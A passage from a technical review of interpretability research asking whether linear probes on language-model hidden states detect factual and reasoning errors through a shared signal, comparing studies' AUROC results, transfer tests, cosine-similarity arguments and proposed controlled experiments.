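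The count depends on what "factual" means. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) instructs its grader to label mistakes in arithmetic, algebra or the use of a theorem as factual errors, and to separate them from sentences that conflict with their context. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) also includes invalid logical steps. By those definitions, many of the errors that Zeng and colleagues attribute to reasoning would be factual, and they do not state their own rule where they give their counts. Here, an error is factual if the model lacked or misremembered something it needed to recall, such as a formula. Some errors in the 98% may be of that kind, but they would have to make up more than two-thirds of all errors to explain the probe's score. Outside mathematics, Hu and colleagues found that at most 5.5% of models' wrong choices about similar scientists occurred when the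 model lacked both relevant facts. The probe is therefore very unlikely to be detecting only wrong facts.

### From reasoning back to facts

If facts and reasoning share a signal, a detector trained on reasoning should also find factual errors. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (August 2026) reports this test, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. The residual stream is the sequence of hidden states from layer to layer. The model reads a question followed by each of several supplied answers, and the detector picks the answer whose hidden states look most valid. The detector combines how the hidden state changes between layers, its direction at six middle and later layers, and which of 128 learned regions it falls into.

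The researchers trained each detector on one multiple-choice benchmark and tested it on factual datasets without retraining. In FACTOR, the detector has to choose the true continuation of a text from four options, where each false option changes a single fact. In VitaminC, it has to judge whether a claim agrees with a supplied passage. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each method picked the right option, for the three training sets that transferred best to other reasoning benchmarks.

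| Method and training set | FACTOR wiki | FACTOR news | FACTOR expert | VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 54.2 | 59.4 | 64.8 | 70.0 |
| Detector, ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 51.8 | 56.2 | 72.9 | 64.6 |
| Detector, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 49.9 | 59.1 | 70.8 | 66.8 |
| Linear probe, average of the same three | 30.0 | 31.2 | 55.5 | 62.3 |
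| Model's own probability for each option | 57.9 | 72.3 | 74.6 | 65.1 |
| Chance | 25 | 25 | 25 | about 46 |

The paper lists chance on VitaminC as 25%, but it also reports that 54.4% of the options are wrong. That implies about two options per question and a chance level near 46%. The expert set has only 236 questions, so its figures are rough.

The detector clearly transfers. On FACTOR wiki, it does about as well as a linear probe trained on that set (52.6%), and on FACTOR news it comes close to the equivalent probe (61.5%). On VitaminC, it falls well short of such a probe (89.0%). Two larger Qwen models give similar results. Detectors trained on the other three sets, which cover elementary science, social situations and plausible continuations of events, transfer less well to the factual sets.

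This supports a shared signal less strongly than it first appears to. Answering a school science question often requires recalling a fact, so the training sets don't test reasoning alone, and none of them requires a written derivation like those in MATH. When trained on ARC-Easy or CommonsenseQA, the plain linear probe, the closest counterpart to the probe of Obeso and colleagues, scored between 25% and 28% on two of the FACTOR sets, which is close to chance. The model's own probabilities outperformed the detector on all three FACTOR sets. Changing one fact in a fluent sentence tends to make the sentence less probable, so a detector could succeed on these sets by picking up on an unlikely word.

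The paper also points out that every region containing factual answers also contains reasoning answers. But on FACTOR expert, using an answer's region to guess whether it is right works 76.1% of the time, while always guessing "wrong" works 75.0% of the time, so the shared regions there carry almost no information about errors.

### Other explanations of the MATH result

The semantic entropy figures in the first table raise the most serious doubt about what the probe detects. For the 8B model, semantic entropy scored 0.852 on MATH, against 0.845 for the linear probe. Obeso and colleagues computed it from the final answers of ten extra solutions and left out the solution they were grading. It therefore measures how much the model's answers to a problem vary, and contains no information about any step in the graded solution. A signal can evidently reach 0.85 on this test without detecting any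 error in the text.

For the 70B model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.793 and the linear probe had 0.864. With 500 solutions, an AUROC in this range has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so the 8B scores are a tie and the gap for the 70B model is probably real. The probe seems to detect something in the 70B model that variation between answers does not capture. If the larger model more often makes the same mistake every time, semantic entropy would not detect those errors, but the researchers did not test this. Every AUROC is also pooled over 500 different problems with one graded solution each. A probe that detected only how hard a problem is would therefore score well, because hard problems produce most of the wrong solutions.

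Length is another possible explanation. A longer solution has more chances of containing a high score, and harder problems tend to need longer solutions. If the token scores were pure noise, the highest score in a pair of solutions would be equally likely to fall on any token, so a wrong solution of 600 tokens would outscore a right one of 200 tokens with probability 600/800, or 0.75. The probe's training might add to this effect. Once ω reaches 1, the loss excludes tokens outside marked items, so nothing in training keeps their scores low, and a mathematical solution consists mostly of such tokens.

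Obeso and colleagues report no control for length, which can matter in practice. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* leaves out a multiple-choice version of TriviaQA, a common set of trivia questions, because choosing the shortest option gets 88.8% of it right. But length is unlikely to explain the whole MATH result. To produce an AUROC of 0.845 from noise, wrong solutions would have to be about 5.5 times as long as right ones. Token entropy and perplexity scored only 0.69 to 0.78 on the same solutions with the same highest-token rule, so although length may well raise the probe's score, something else separates it from those baselines.

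Obeso and colleagues trained an adapter version of the probe for each of their five models and tested it on the other models' answers. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on a model's own answers. When a model processes another model's text, its hidden states can show whether the text is plausible or contradicts what the model has learned, but not whether the writing model managed to recall a fact. Probes on larger models were better at detecting errors in other models' text, as one would expect if knowledge helps, although the larger models also had bigger adapters. The main probes were also trained mostly on other models' text, which made up 15,000 of the 25,000 training answers for the 8B model.

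These results are consistent with a general error signal, but the signal may reflect the false text itself rather than the state of the model that wrote it. The researchers ran the cross-model test only on factual answers, not on MATH.

The training labels also cover more than "made-up entities". Dates are among the most common marked items, and the sample that Obeso and colleagues print includes quantities such as "43.5 meters" and "over 50 patents". It also includes whole claims, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", where the academy is real and any error would be in the relation. So the probe had already been trained on wrong numbers and wrong relations before it was tested on MATH. Broader training seems to help. Probes trained on long answers did nearly as well on trivia as probes trained on trivia, but when tested on long answers, probes trained only on trivia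 scored about 0.10 lower in AUROC than those trained on long answers.

A single probe could therefore combine two signals. In the earlier two-entry example, a probe whose training labels include both missing facts and wrong sums will put weight on both entries and work on both tasks, even though the entries are unrelated. The detector that Zeng and colleagues built explicitly combines signals. It adds a representation term, which measures how well the model's internal representations can capture the right answer, to instability terms, which measure how fast small disturbances grow as the model writes. The representation term had a correlation of 0.84 on SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages, and 0.42 on MATH-500, while the instability terms had correlations of 0.39 and 0.88. The combined score covers both facts and mathematics, but relies mostly on different terms for each.

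### An experiment to separate the explanations

Testing the same probe on matched pairs of solutions could settle much of this. For each MATH problem, a researcher would sample perhaps 20 solutions from the same model and keep the problems with both right and wrong ones. They would then pair each wrong solution with a right solution to the same problem of about the same length. A probe that relies on difficulty or length will score about 0.5, because both are matched within each pair.

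The position of the probe's highest score is also informative. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) includes instructions for copying out every wrong passage in a mathematical solution word for word. Researchers could use such labels to check whether the probe's score peaks at the faulty step. They should compare faulty steps with correct steps of the same kind, because the model's internal states are similar in many respects for both. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* found that probes trained on correct reasoning to identify the kind of step in progress worked only modestly worse on steps containing errors.

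It would also help to retrain the probe after removing quantities, dates and whole claims from its labels, leaving only names and citations. The explanations predict different results:

| What the probe responds to | AUROC within matched pairs | Where the score peaks | After retraining on names and citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general sign of error | well above 0.5 | on the faulty step | stays high on MATH |
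| How hard the problem is | about 0.5 | no link to the faulty step | probably changes little |
| Solution length | about 0.5 | no link to the faulty step | probably changes little |
| Wrong numbers and relations, learned separately from names | well above 0.5 | on the faulty step | falls on MATH |

Finally, a second model of similar ability, with its own entity probe, could read the same matched solutions. If its probe ranked them as well as the probe on the model that wrote them, any comparable model should be able to detect the sign of error from the text. If the original model's probe ranked them better, that model's hidden states would contain information about the mistake that the text alone does not reveal.

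## The view that each kind of task has its own signal

Cencerrado and colleagues fitted a direction to trivia questions. It also predicted which single sums a model would get right, but it was little better than guessing on school word problems. A new direction fitted to the word problems did moderately well. The researchers favour the view that hidden states reveal errors in reasoning too, but along different directions from errors about facts. If so, a direction fitted to facts will fail on reasoning, but fitting a new one by the same method will work.

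### A direction fitted to trivia

The study, from September 2025, covers six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered every question by always choosing the most probable next token. The direction w is, as before, the average hidden state at the end of questions answered correctly minus the average for the others. A new question with hidden state h gets

score = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

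where μ is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Two averages need little data, and 160 trivia questions were enough for a usable direction. With 2,560, it was as good as with the full set of about 48,500.

For each model, the researchers chose the layer that worked best on 10,000 separate trivia questions. They then tested the direction, unchanged, on five other question sets. Three cover facts: the country a city is in, a notable person's birth year, and the country that won a given Olympic event. The other two are single sums, such as 5 plus 2, and GSM8K, the school word problems that include Natalia's clip sales. The table gives AUROCs, and its last column also shows GSM8K at the layer that worked best for it.

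| Model | Trivia | People | Cities | Medals | Single sums | GSM8K | GSM8K, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
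| Ministral 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The results on sums rule out a simple split between facts and numbers. In five of the six models, the trivia direction worked better on sums than on trivia. The wording of the questions can't be the only reason, because a classifier trained on the text of the same trivia questions scored only 0.34 to 0.53 on sums. However, a model may have memorised some of the sums. On GSM8K, the direction averaged 0.56 and the text classifier 0.57, so the hidden state added nothing there.

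Results also differ among the factual sets. For Qwen, the direction did no better on medals than on word problems. In some models, some of the spontaneous "I don't know" replies were to questions at the very bottom of the scale, so on facts the direction also tracks the model's tendency to abstain.

The hidden state at the end of a GSM8K word problem holds some information about whether the model will solve it, so the low GSM8K scores are not explained by a complete lack of information. Cencerrado and colleagues fitted a direction to GSM8K itself and used it to predict which new problems the model would get right. The predictions were correct 65% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for the trivia direction. These percentages must give right and wrong answers equal weight, because Mistral solved only 10.7% of the problems and always predicting failure would otherwise score 89%. If the scores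 for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, 66% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.72.

The 50% slightly understates how well the trivia direction works, because sorting needs a threshold as well as a ranking, and a threshold set on trivia may put every word problem on the same side. For Llama 3.3 70B on single sums, for example, the trivia direction sorted only 52% correctly despite its AUROC of 0.84. The AUROCs in the table are therefore better evidence of failed transfer.

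The choice of layer also matters. In Llama 3.3 70B, the best layer for trivia was layer 76 of 80, where the AUROC was 0.50 on GSM8K and 0.84 on single sums. At layer 32, these rose to 0.63 and 0.98. Some of the apparent failure therefore comes from reading the wrong layer, though even at the best layers the AUROC on GSM8K is only 0.55 to 0.68. In Ministral, the best layer was layer 2, which is so early that the direction may be tracking something superficial, such as the length of the problem.

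Another limit of the study is that the models probably answered the GSM8K problems without writing out their working. Their accuracy ranged from 11% to 44%. Llama 3.3 70B solved 36% of the problems, but it normally solves nearly all of them when it writes out its working. The study therefore provides little evidence about errors in written derivations, where the probe that Obeso and colleagues trained on made-up entities did well.

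### Two signals in two dimensions

The table gives numbers for the earlier example of hidden states with two entries. The first entry separates right from wrong answers to factual questions, and the second does so for reasoning problems. There are four questions for each task, and the last three columns give their scores along directions fitted to the factual questions, to the reasoning problems and to all eight together.

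| Task | Outcome | Hidden state | Fact direction | Reasoning direction | Joint direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | right | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Fact | right | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 0.7 |
| Fact | wrong | (−2, 1) | −2 | 1 | −0.7 |
| Fact | wrong | (−2, −1) | −2 | −1 | −2.1 |
| Reasoning | right | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Reasoning | right | (−1, 2) | −1 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | wrong | (1, −2) | 1 | −2 | −0.7 |
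| Reasoning | wrong | (−1, −2) | −1 | −2 | −2.1 |

The right factual answers average (2, 0) and the wrong ones (−2, 0), so the fact direction is (4, 0) and the score is the first entry. This score ranks the factual answers perfectly. On reasoning, the right and wrong answers both score 1 and −1, so the AUROC is 0.5. The reasoning direction, (0, 4), ranks the reasoning answers perfectly but the factual ones no better than chance. The two directions are at right angles, or orthogonal, so their cosine similarity (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths) is 0. It would be 1 if they pointed the same way.

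The joint direction, (2, 2), perfectly separates right from wrong answers on both tasks, although it only adds two unrelated signals together. If a third task had its own signal in a third entry, and its right and wrong answers had the same distribution in the first two entries, the joint direction would do no better than guessing on that task. To find out whether a signal is shared, researchers have to test on a kind of task left out of training.

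### Transfer between similar skills

Error probes had already shown this pattern in October 2024. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) used ten datasets and four models to train probes on the hidden state at the answer tokens, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Probes trained and tested on mathematics reached AUROCs of 0.92 for a chat version of Mistral 7B and 0.95 for one of Llama 3 8B. Probes trained and tested on trivia reached 0.85 and 0.83, so mathematical errors were, if anything, easier to detect.

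They then tested each probe on the other nine datasets. They counted an AUROC of 0.2 as 0.8 because a reversed signal still carries information. By this generous measure, most pairs of datasets showed some transfer. But a much simpler signal, the lowest raw score the model gave to any token of its answer, did about as well. The probes clearly beat it only between datasets that require similar skills, such as trivia and questions about films, or different tests of common sense. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness. They also reported an exception they could not explain, the asymmetric transfer between trivia and mathematics.

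Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, obtained similar results with seven datasets and three models. Probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but not reliably between these sets and either biology questions or two sets of arithmetic word problems. Azizian and colleagues read the hidden state at the end of the answer, so the failure on GSM8K can't be due only to Cencerrado and colleagues reading it at an earlier point.

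Azizian and colleagues also trained probes that had to set most of their weights to zero. These worked about as well as ordinary probes. For most pairs of tasks, the two probes shared fewer than 15% of the entries they used.

The researchers suggest that probes fail to transfer because hidden states from different tasks form separate clusters. This can't be the full explanation, because shifting all of a task's hidden states by the same amount changes every score equally. Such a shift can make thresholds inaccurate, but it doesn't change the ranking within the task, so the AUROC stays the same. The AUROC falls only if the difference between right and wrong answers points in another direction, or if other variation along the probe's direction obscures that difference.

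Misplaced thresholds can also make a probe approve too many wrong answers. Azizian and colleagues wanted a probe to approve at most 30% of wrong answers on a task it hadn't been trained on. With ordinary thresholds it approved 34% on average, but in a fifth of the tests it approved about 69% or more. The most cautious method they tried cut the average to 9%, but the probe then approved only 24% of the right answers.

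### Facts against numbers, or one step against several

Cencerrado's results on single sums and word problems suggest that the number of steps matters more than the subject, but word problems also differ from sums in length and language. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, varied the number of steps under tighter control. Their evidence is only indirect, because their probes classify supplied statements as true or false rather than predict whether the model's own answer is right.

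The simplest factual statements have the form "The city of Paris is in France." Harder ones negate such a statement, join two of them, or give the number of cities in a list that belong to a country. The arithmetic statements are equations with one, two or three operations, and the false ones are off by at most 10.

At layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on equations with one operation transferred to the simple factual statements, their negations and the joined pairs with an average AUROC of 0.96. Arithmetic and facts can evidently share a direction. Transfer broke down within each subject as the steps increased. A probe trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57 on lists of five, where a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. All these statements draw on the same knowledge of where cities are, so missing facts cannot explain the gap. (A list of two needs no real counting,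 since it is enough to check each city.)

The counting result fits the view that different tasks have different signals, because the longer lists have a readable signal that the other probe misses. The result for longer equations is less clear, because in one version of the prompt even a probe trained on equations with three operations scored only 0.59 on new ones, which left hardly any signal to transfer. A model that has to judge (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 without writing anything down may not have worked out whether it is true by the last token. Statements with more steps are also longer in this design, so Poulis and colleagues could not rule out an effect of length.

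"Reasoning" may itself be too broad a category. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026) tests transfer between every pair of 25 tasks, using probes that separate "recovering" states from failed ones. The average AUROC across pairs was about 0.66 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.63 in Qwen 2.5 7B, against 0.52 and 0.51 for control probes. Arithmetic tasks transferred better to one another than to or from other types of reasoning, and the difference was larger than in any of 100,000 random shuffles of the type labels among the tasks. These results suggest a weak signal common to many tasks and a stronger one within arithmetic. Read literally, the title of *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* would rule out the common signal.

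The signal may differ even between sets of mathematics problems. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tracks a probe's score throughout a model's written reasoning instead of reading it once. The extra information helped across problem categories within a dataset. It did not help between GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, in five Qwen and Llama models, but it did in Gemma models.

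Transfer can also work in only one direction. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses probes to predict the outcome when a model checks its own answer, both on trivia and on an inference task (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). A probe trained on inference had an AUROC of 0.93 on trivia, close to the 0.99 of a probe trained on trivia itself. But a probe trained on trivia scored 0.59 on inference, against 0.87 for a probe trained on inference. The angle between the two probes' directions is the same both ways, so it cannot explain this difference. Perhaps the inference probe learned an error signal that both tasks share, while the trivia probe mostly learned something about facts. If so, facts and reasoning could share a signal even when a probe trained on facts fails on reasoning.

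### Training on several datasets at once

A probe trained on only one dataset may learn that dataset's quirks even if a general error signal exists. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tested whether more varied training would fix this. They gave models questions with supplied answers, trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and tested it on school science, everyday knowledge and fact checking. In eight models, the probe's average AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, although a probe trained separately on each dataset could detect errors in that dataset.

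Training on several datasets and testing on another raised the average AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-trained models. In Mistral 7B, for example, it rose from 0.39 to 0.81, and in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.66 to 0.91. Three older GPT-2 models stayed between 0.50 and 0.56. They are smaller and had no instruction training, and the study doesn't show which difference matters.

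This is evidence that several kinds of question share a signal, since the test set was left out of training. It doesn't extend to multi-step reasoning, because none of the datasets contains mathematics. The gain may also have come from adding datasets that probably resemble the test sets more closely than TruthfulQA, which is unusual because it was built from falsehoods that people often repeat. If so, a single well-chosen dataset might have done as well as several.

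Cho and colleagues left one more dataset, HaluEval, out of these averages. The TruthfulQA probe scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on it, while a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. They attribute the failure to the two probes' directions being nearly perpendicular, with an absolute cosine similarity of 0.08. But an unrelated direction should score about 0.5. A score of 0.18 means that the probe ranks most pairs the wrong way round, so some relationship it learned from TruthfulQA is reversed on HaluEval.

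*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) likewise argues that poor transfer from single datasets does not rule out a general direction. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on all the kinds of true and false statement in the study did well on every one. Probes trained on other kinds had transferred poorly to several of these, including statements in which the model falsely agrees with a user. But the probe that did well had been trained on every kind, so it could be like the joint direction in the two-entry example. The result shows that one probe can cover many tasks, which is useful in practice, but not that the tasks share a signal.

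Azizian and colleagues ran both versions of the test and included mathematics. A single probe trained on all seven datasets performed nearly as well as separate probes trained on each one. Adding up the weights of the seven separate probes gave roughly the same result, as would be expected if they detected mostly separate signals. When the researchers trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, the AUROC fell substantially.

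They tried to improve transfer in two ways. First, they searched for the best weighted sum of the other six directions, using labelled answers from the target task to choose the weights. The result still did worse than a probe trained on the target task, so no weighted sum of the six directions captured all of that task's signal. Second, they replaced the linear probe with 16 small networks and a component that chose among them for each input. This did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets. The failure on mathematics is more striking because the training data still included one of the two sets of word problems when the other was the target.

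These results only partly conflict with those of Cho and colleagues. Joint training seems to help when the new task resembles some of the training tasks and its answers have a similar form. Poulis and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer, so seven may also be too few.

### What a small cosine shows

Researchers often cite the angle between two directions as evidence that the signals are separate. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (October 2026) measured this angle in five models. They subtracted the average hidden state of wrong answers from that of the right answer, averaged the differences over about 50 questions to get a direction, and compared the directions for school science, high-school biology and TruthfulQA. In three models, every cosine was below 0.16 in absolute value. The largest in any model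 was 0.31.

Yet the science direction worked on biology in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, even though the cosine between the science and biology directions was below 0.16. Choosing answers by the science direction was 20 percentage points more accurate than choosing them by the model's own probabilities. The direction fitted to biology gave no improvement, which Armstrong and colleagues attribute to the small number of biology examples, between 10 and 30 per subject.

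Such noise lowers cosines even when two datasets share the same underlying direction. Suppose each estimate is the true direction, with length 1, plus a random error of length n. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random errors are almost at right angles to each other and to the true direction, so the cosine between two estimates is about

1/(1 + n²)

If n is 3, the cosine is 0.1 even though the true directions are identical. A simple control is to split one dataset in half, fit a direction to each half and measure the cosine between them. If that cosine is also 0.1, then a cosine of 0.1 between datasets is not evidence that their directions differ.

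"Near-orthogonal" can also be too strong a term. Azizian and colleagues use it for cosines below 0.5, but a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. The hidden states in their main model have 3,584 entries, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.3 is far too large to be chance. In their data, cosines accounted for only about 35% of the variation in how much AUROC fell in transfer.

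Small cosines also occur between directions that are both about facts. Cencerrado and colleagues found that most of the directions fitted to their smaller datasets were orthogonal, including some of these pairs. Direct tests of transfer are stronger evidence than angles. Armstrong and colleagues found that the science direction made models 11 to 27 points worse at choosing natural endings for short passages. But even directions fitted to that task did worse than the models' own probabilities in two of three models, so the task isn't a good test of transfer. Their study contains no multi-step mathematics.

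### Could the probes be reading the format?

Datasets differ in vocabulary, length and layout as well as in the skills they require, and hidden states reflect these differences. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* that this undermines claims about separate kinds of reasoning. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three datasets, chosen to represent deduction, generalising from examples, and finding the best explanation. A probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. When the researchers removed the part of the hidden states that they could predict from the dataset's identity, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to 33.5%, about the same as guessing.

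The fall doesn't show whether the model represents reasoning separately from format. Each of the three kinds of reasoning was tested on its own dataset, so removing the dataset's identity also removed the kind of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may discard a real signal, and suggest removing only the number of options and the length. They also steered the model from one kind of reasoning towards another, which corrected 40% of its wrong answers, compared with 32% for random directions. With at most 15 questions, that difference could easily be chance.

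The objection applies fully to claims that one direction separates recall from computation. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) finds such a direction by subtracting the average hidden state for one category of question from the average for another. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) does the same with multi-step mathematics and factual questions, and uses the result to guide a model's training. Word problems and trivia differ as text, so the subtraction will pick up those differences along with any difference in how the model processes them. The 2025 paper also changes hidden states along its direction to shift the model between recall and reasoning. This is better evidence than separation alone, provided that equally large changes along random directions don't have the same effect. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that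 a single direction can separate the two kinds of question, but examines whether that direction stays the same after further training.

Even if a direction does separate recall from computation, it would indicate only which kind of task the model is doing. It wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, or show that errors in the two kinds of task have different signals.

This objection is weaker against correctness probes trained and tested within one dataset. GSM8K questions all have much the same format, so format can't explain why a direction fitted to GSM8K separates the problems a model solves from those it fails. Problem difficulty might explain it, as Ashuach and colleagues found that other models' hidden states predict a model's success on mathematics about as well as its own hidden states do.

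The problem returns when datasets are pooled, because a detector can then score well just by telling the tasks apart. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) re-examined a leading detector on a benchmark with three tasks: answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into text. For Llama 2 7B, the detector's AUROC was 0.73 on the whole benchmark but between 0.40 and 0.64 on the individual tasks. The model made unsupported claims in 86% of its answers to the structured-data task and about half of its other answers. A rule that flagged every structured-data answer and no others, without reading any of them, scored 0.71.

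The same could happen with a probe trained on trivia and mathematics together. Suppose a model gets 80% of trivia questions and 15% of word problems right, with equal numbers of each. Word problems then make up 81% of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones. A probe that could only tell trivia from word problems would have a pooled AUROC of 0.83, although it could not rank any two word problems. Researchers therefore need to report a joint probe's results separately for each dataset, as Cencerrado, Azizian and their colleagues did.

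Format can also make a shared signal look like two. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple factual statements, the two probes' directions were almost orthogonal in early and middle layers. So when trivia and word problems give orthogonal directions, some of the angle may come from how they are presented. Adding the question also improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. A probe trained on equations with two operations transferred only weakly without the question but averaged 0.96 with it.

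### A test on an unseen kind of reasoning

The most useful experiment would combine the joint training of Cho and colleagues with the controlled statements of Poulis and colleagues. Researchers would write factual questions, sums, counting problems, logical deductions and multi-step word problems in one common format, with similar lengths and several datasets of each kind. The model would write its own solutions. Researchers would then train probes at several layers on all but one kind of task and test them on the remaining kind without any adjustment.

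The test should leave a whole kind of task out of training, because a probe trained on one set of word problems may succeed on another by learning features specific to word problems. The baselines should be a probe trained on the missing kind, using the same number of examples, and a classifier that sees only the text. If the joint probe scores 0.85 and the specialised one scores 0.87, the tasks share most of their signal. If the joint probe scores near 0.5 instead, that would mean the missing kind has its own signal. The partial transfer in the 25-task study makes an intermediate score more likely, perhaps 0.65, with a common signal too weak to replace retraining.

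Even a high score could come from detecting hard questions rather than wrong solutions. Testing on matched pairs of right and wrong solutions, as proposed earlier for the entity probe, would rule this out.

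## The view that reasoning signals measure the problem, not the model

A probe that predicts failure on mathematics may have learned only which problems look hard. Most models fail at olympiad geometry, and any model that reads such a problem can represent its topic, its length and the number of conditions it sets. If the probe detects only these features, uncertainty signals for reasoning differ in kind from those for facts, because whether a model can recall where Hungerford is depends on what that particular model has stored.

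Researchers can test this view by comparing two probes. One predicts a model's successes from that model's own hidden states, and the other predicts the same successes from the hidden states of a different model given the same questions. The difference between their AUROCs is the self-probe advantage, which Ashuach and colleagues call the premium gap. If the first probe detects only features of the problem, it should have no advantage.

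### Predicting one model's success from another's hidden states

On ordinary test sets, several teams found that a model has little or no advantage over other models in predicting its own correctness. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict from an exam question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were 77.6% accurate and Qwen's were 78.2% accurate. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because Llama gets 78.3% of these questions right, so always predicting success would have done as well.

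In a second, more informative experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained one small model on the successes and failures of eight models, and separate copies on those of one model each. These predictors were given the answer as well as the question. The shared predictor's AUROC was 0.041 higher on average, and it was also higher on turning questions into database queries (0.89 against 0.84 for one Qwen model). Evidently, the successes and failures of other models help to predict those of a given model.

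Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Router*, applied the idea to 11 large models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, whose hidden states outsiders cannot read. They used the hidden states of an open model, Qwen3.5-122B, at the end of each question to predict the successes of the 11 models, with AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.91. When the target was itself an open model, another model's hidden states could predict its successes better than its own did. But the questions came from ten benchmarks, so part of the score may come from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones. For a second group of nine models, the average AUROC on one very hard benchmark was only 0.64 when the researchers left that benchmark out of the predictor's training data.

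Ashuach and colleagues made the comparison more carefully in April 2026, using three models of similar size (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B). Three of their datasets test recall (TriviaQA, Mintaka and HotpotQA) and two test mathematics (MATH and GSM1K, a set of school word problems like those in GSM8K). The models could write up to 2,048 tokens of working on the mathematics problems, so those results concern written derivations. The GSM8K test by Cencerrado and colleagues probably did not involve written working.

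The researchers recorded each model's hidden state at the last token of the question, at every fifth layer, and averaged the AUROCs over layers. They also took representations from an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers for uses such as search and does not answer questions. On mathematics, the other models and even the embedding model predicted a model's successes as well as its own hidden states did. On facts, Gemma was the only model whose own hidden states predicted its successes better than the other models' did, by an AUROC difference of about 0.02. But Gemma's hidden states were also the best at predicting the other models' successes, so they may simply represent questions in more detail.

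### Questions on which the models disagree

These ties do not prove that private knowledge is absent, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In this study, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. A probe that detects whether its own model will succeed can therefore also predict another model's success.

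Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. They both get the same 50 right and the same 30 wrong, and each is the only one to get 10 of the remaining 20 right. Suppose also that a probe on the second model perfectly predicts that model's successes and contains nothing specific to the first model. The probe still predicts the first model's successes with an AUROC of 0.79. But on the 20 questions that only one model gets right, its AUROC for the first model is zero, because the first model is right exactly when the second is wrong.

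Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on the disputed ones. (If they had also trained on disputed questions alone, a probe could have learned to reverse the other model's signal.) Restricting the test in this way also removes much of the effect of difficulty. In a standard model of test results, a question has difficulty d, and two models with skills a and b answer it correctly with probabilities σ(a − d) and σ(b − d). If exactly one of them succeeds, the odds that it was the first are

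e^(a − b)

The difficulty d cancels out. With a = 1 and b = 0, the first model is right on 73% of disputed questions, however hard they are. A probe that read only d would then have an AUROC of 0.5 on these questions. The relative strengths of real models also vary by topic, so d cancels only approximately.

The table shows the self-probe's AUROC minus the AUROC of the best probe on another model, for disputed questions. The results come from an extended version of the test that adds the larger Qwen 3 32B.

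| Model predicted | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

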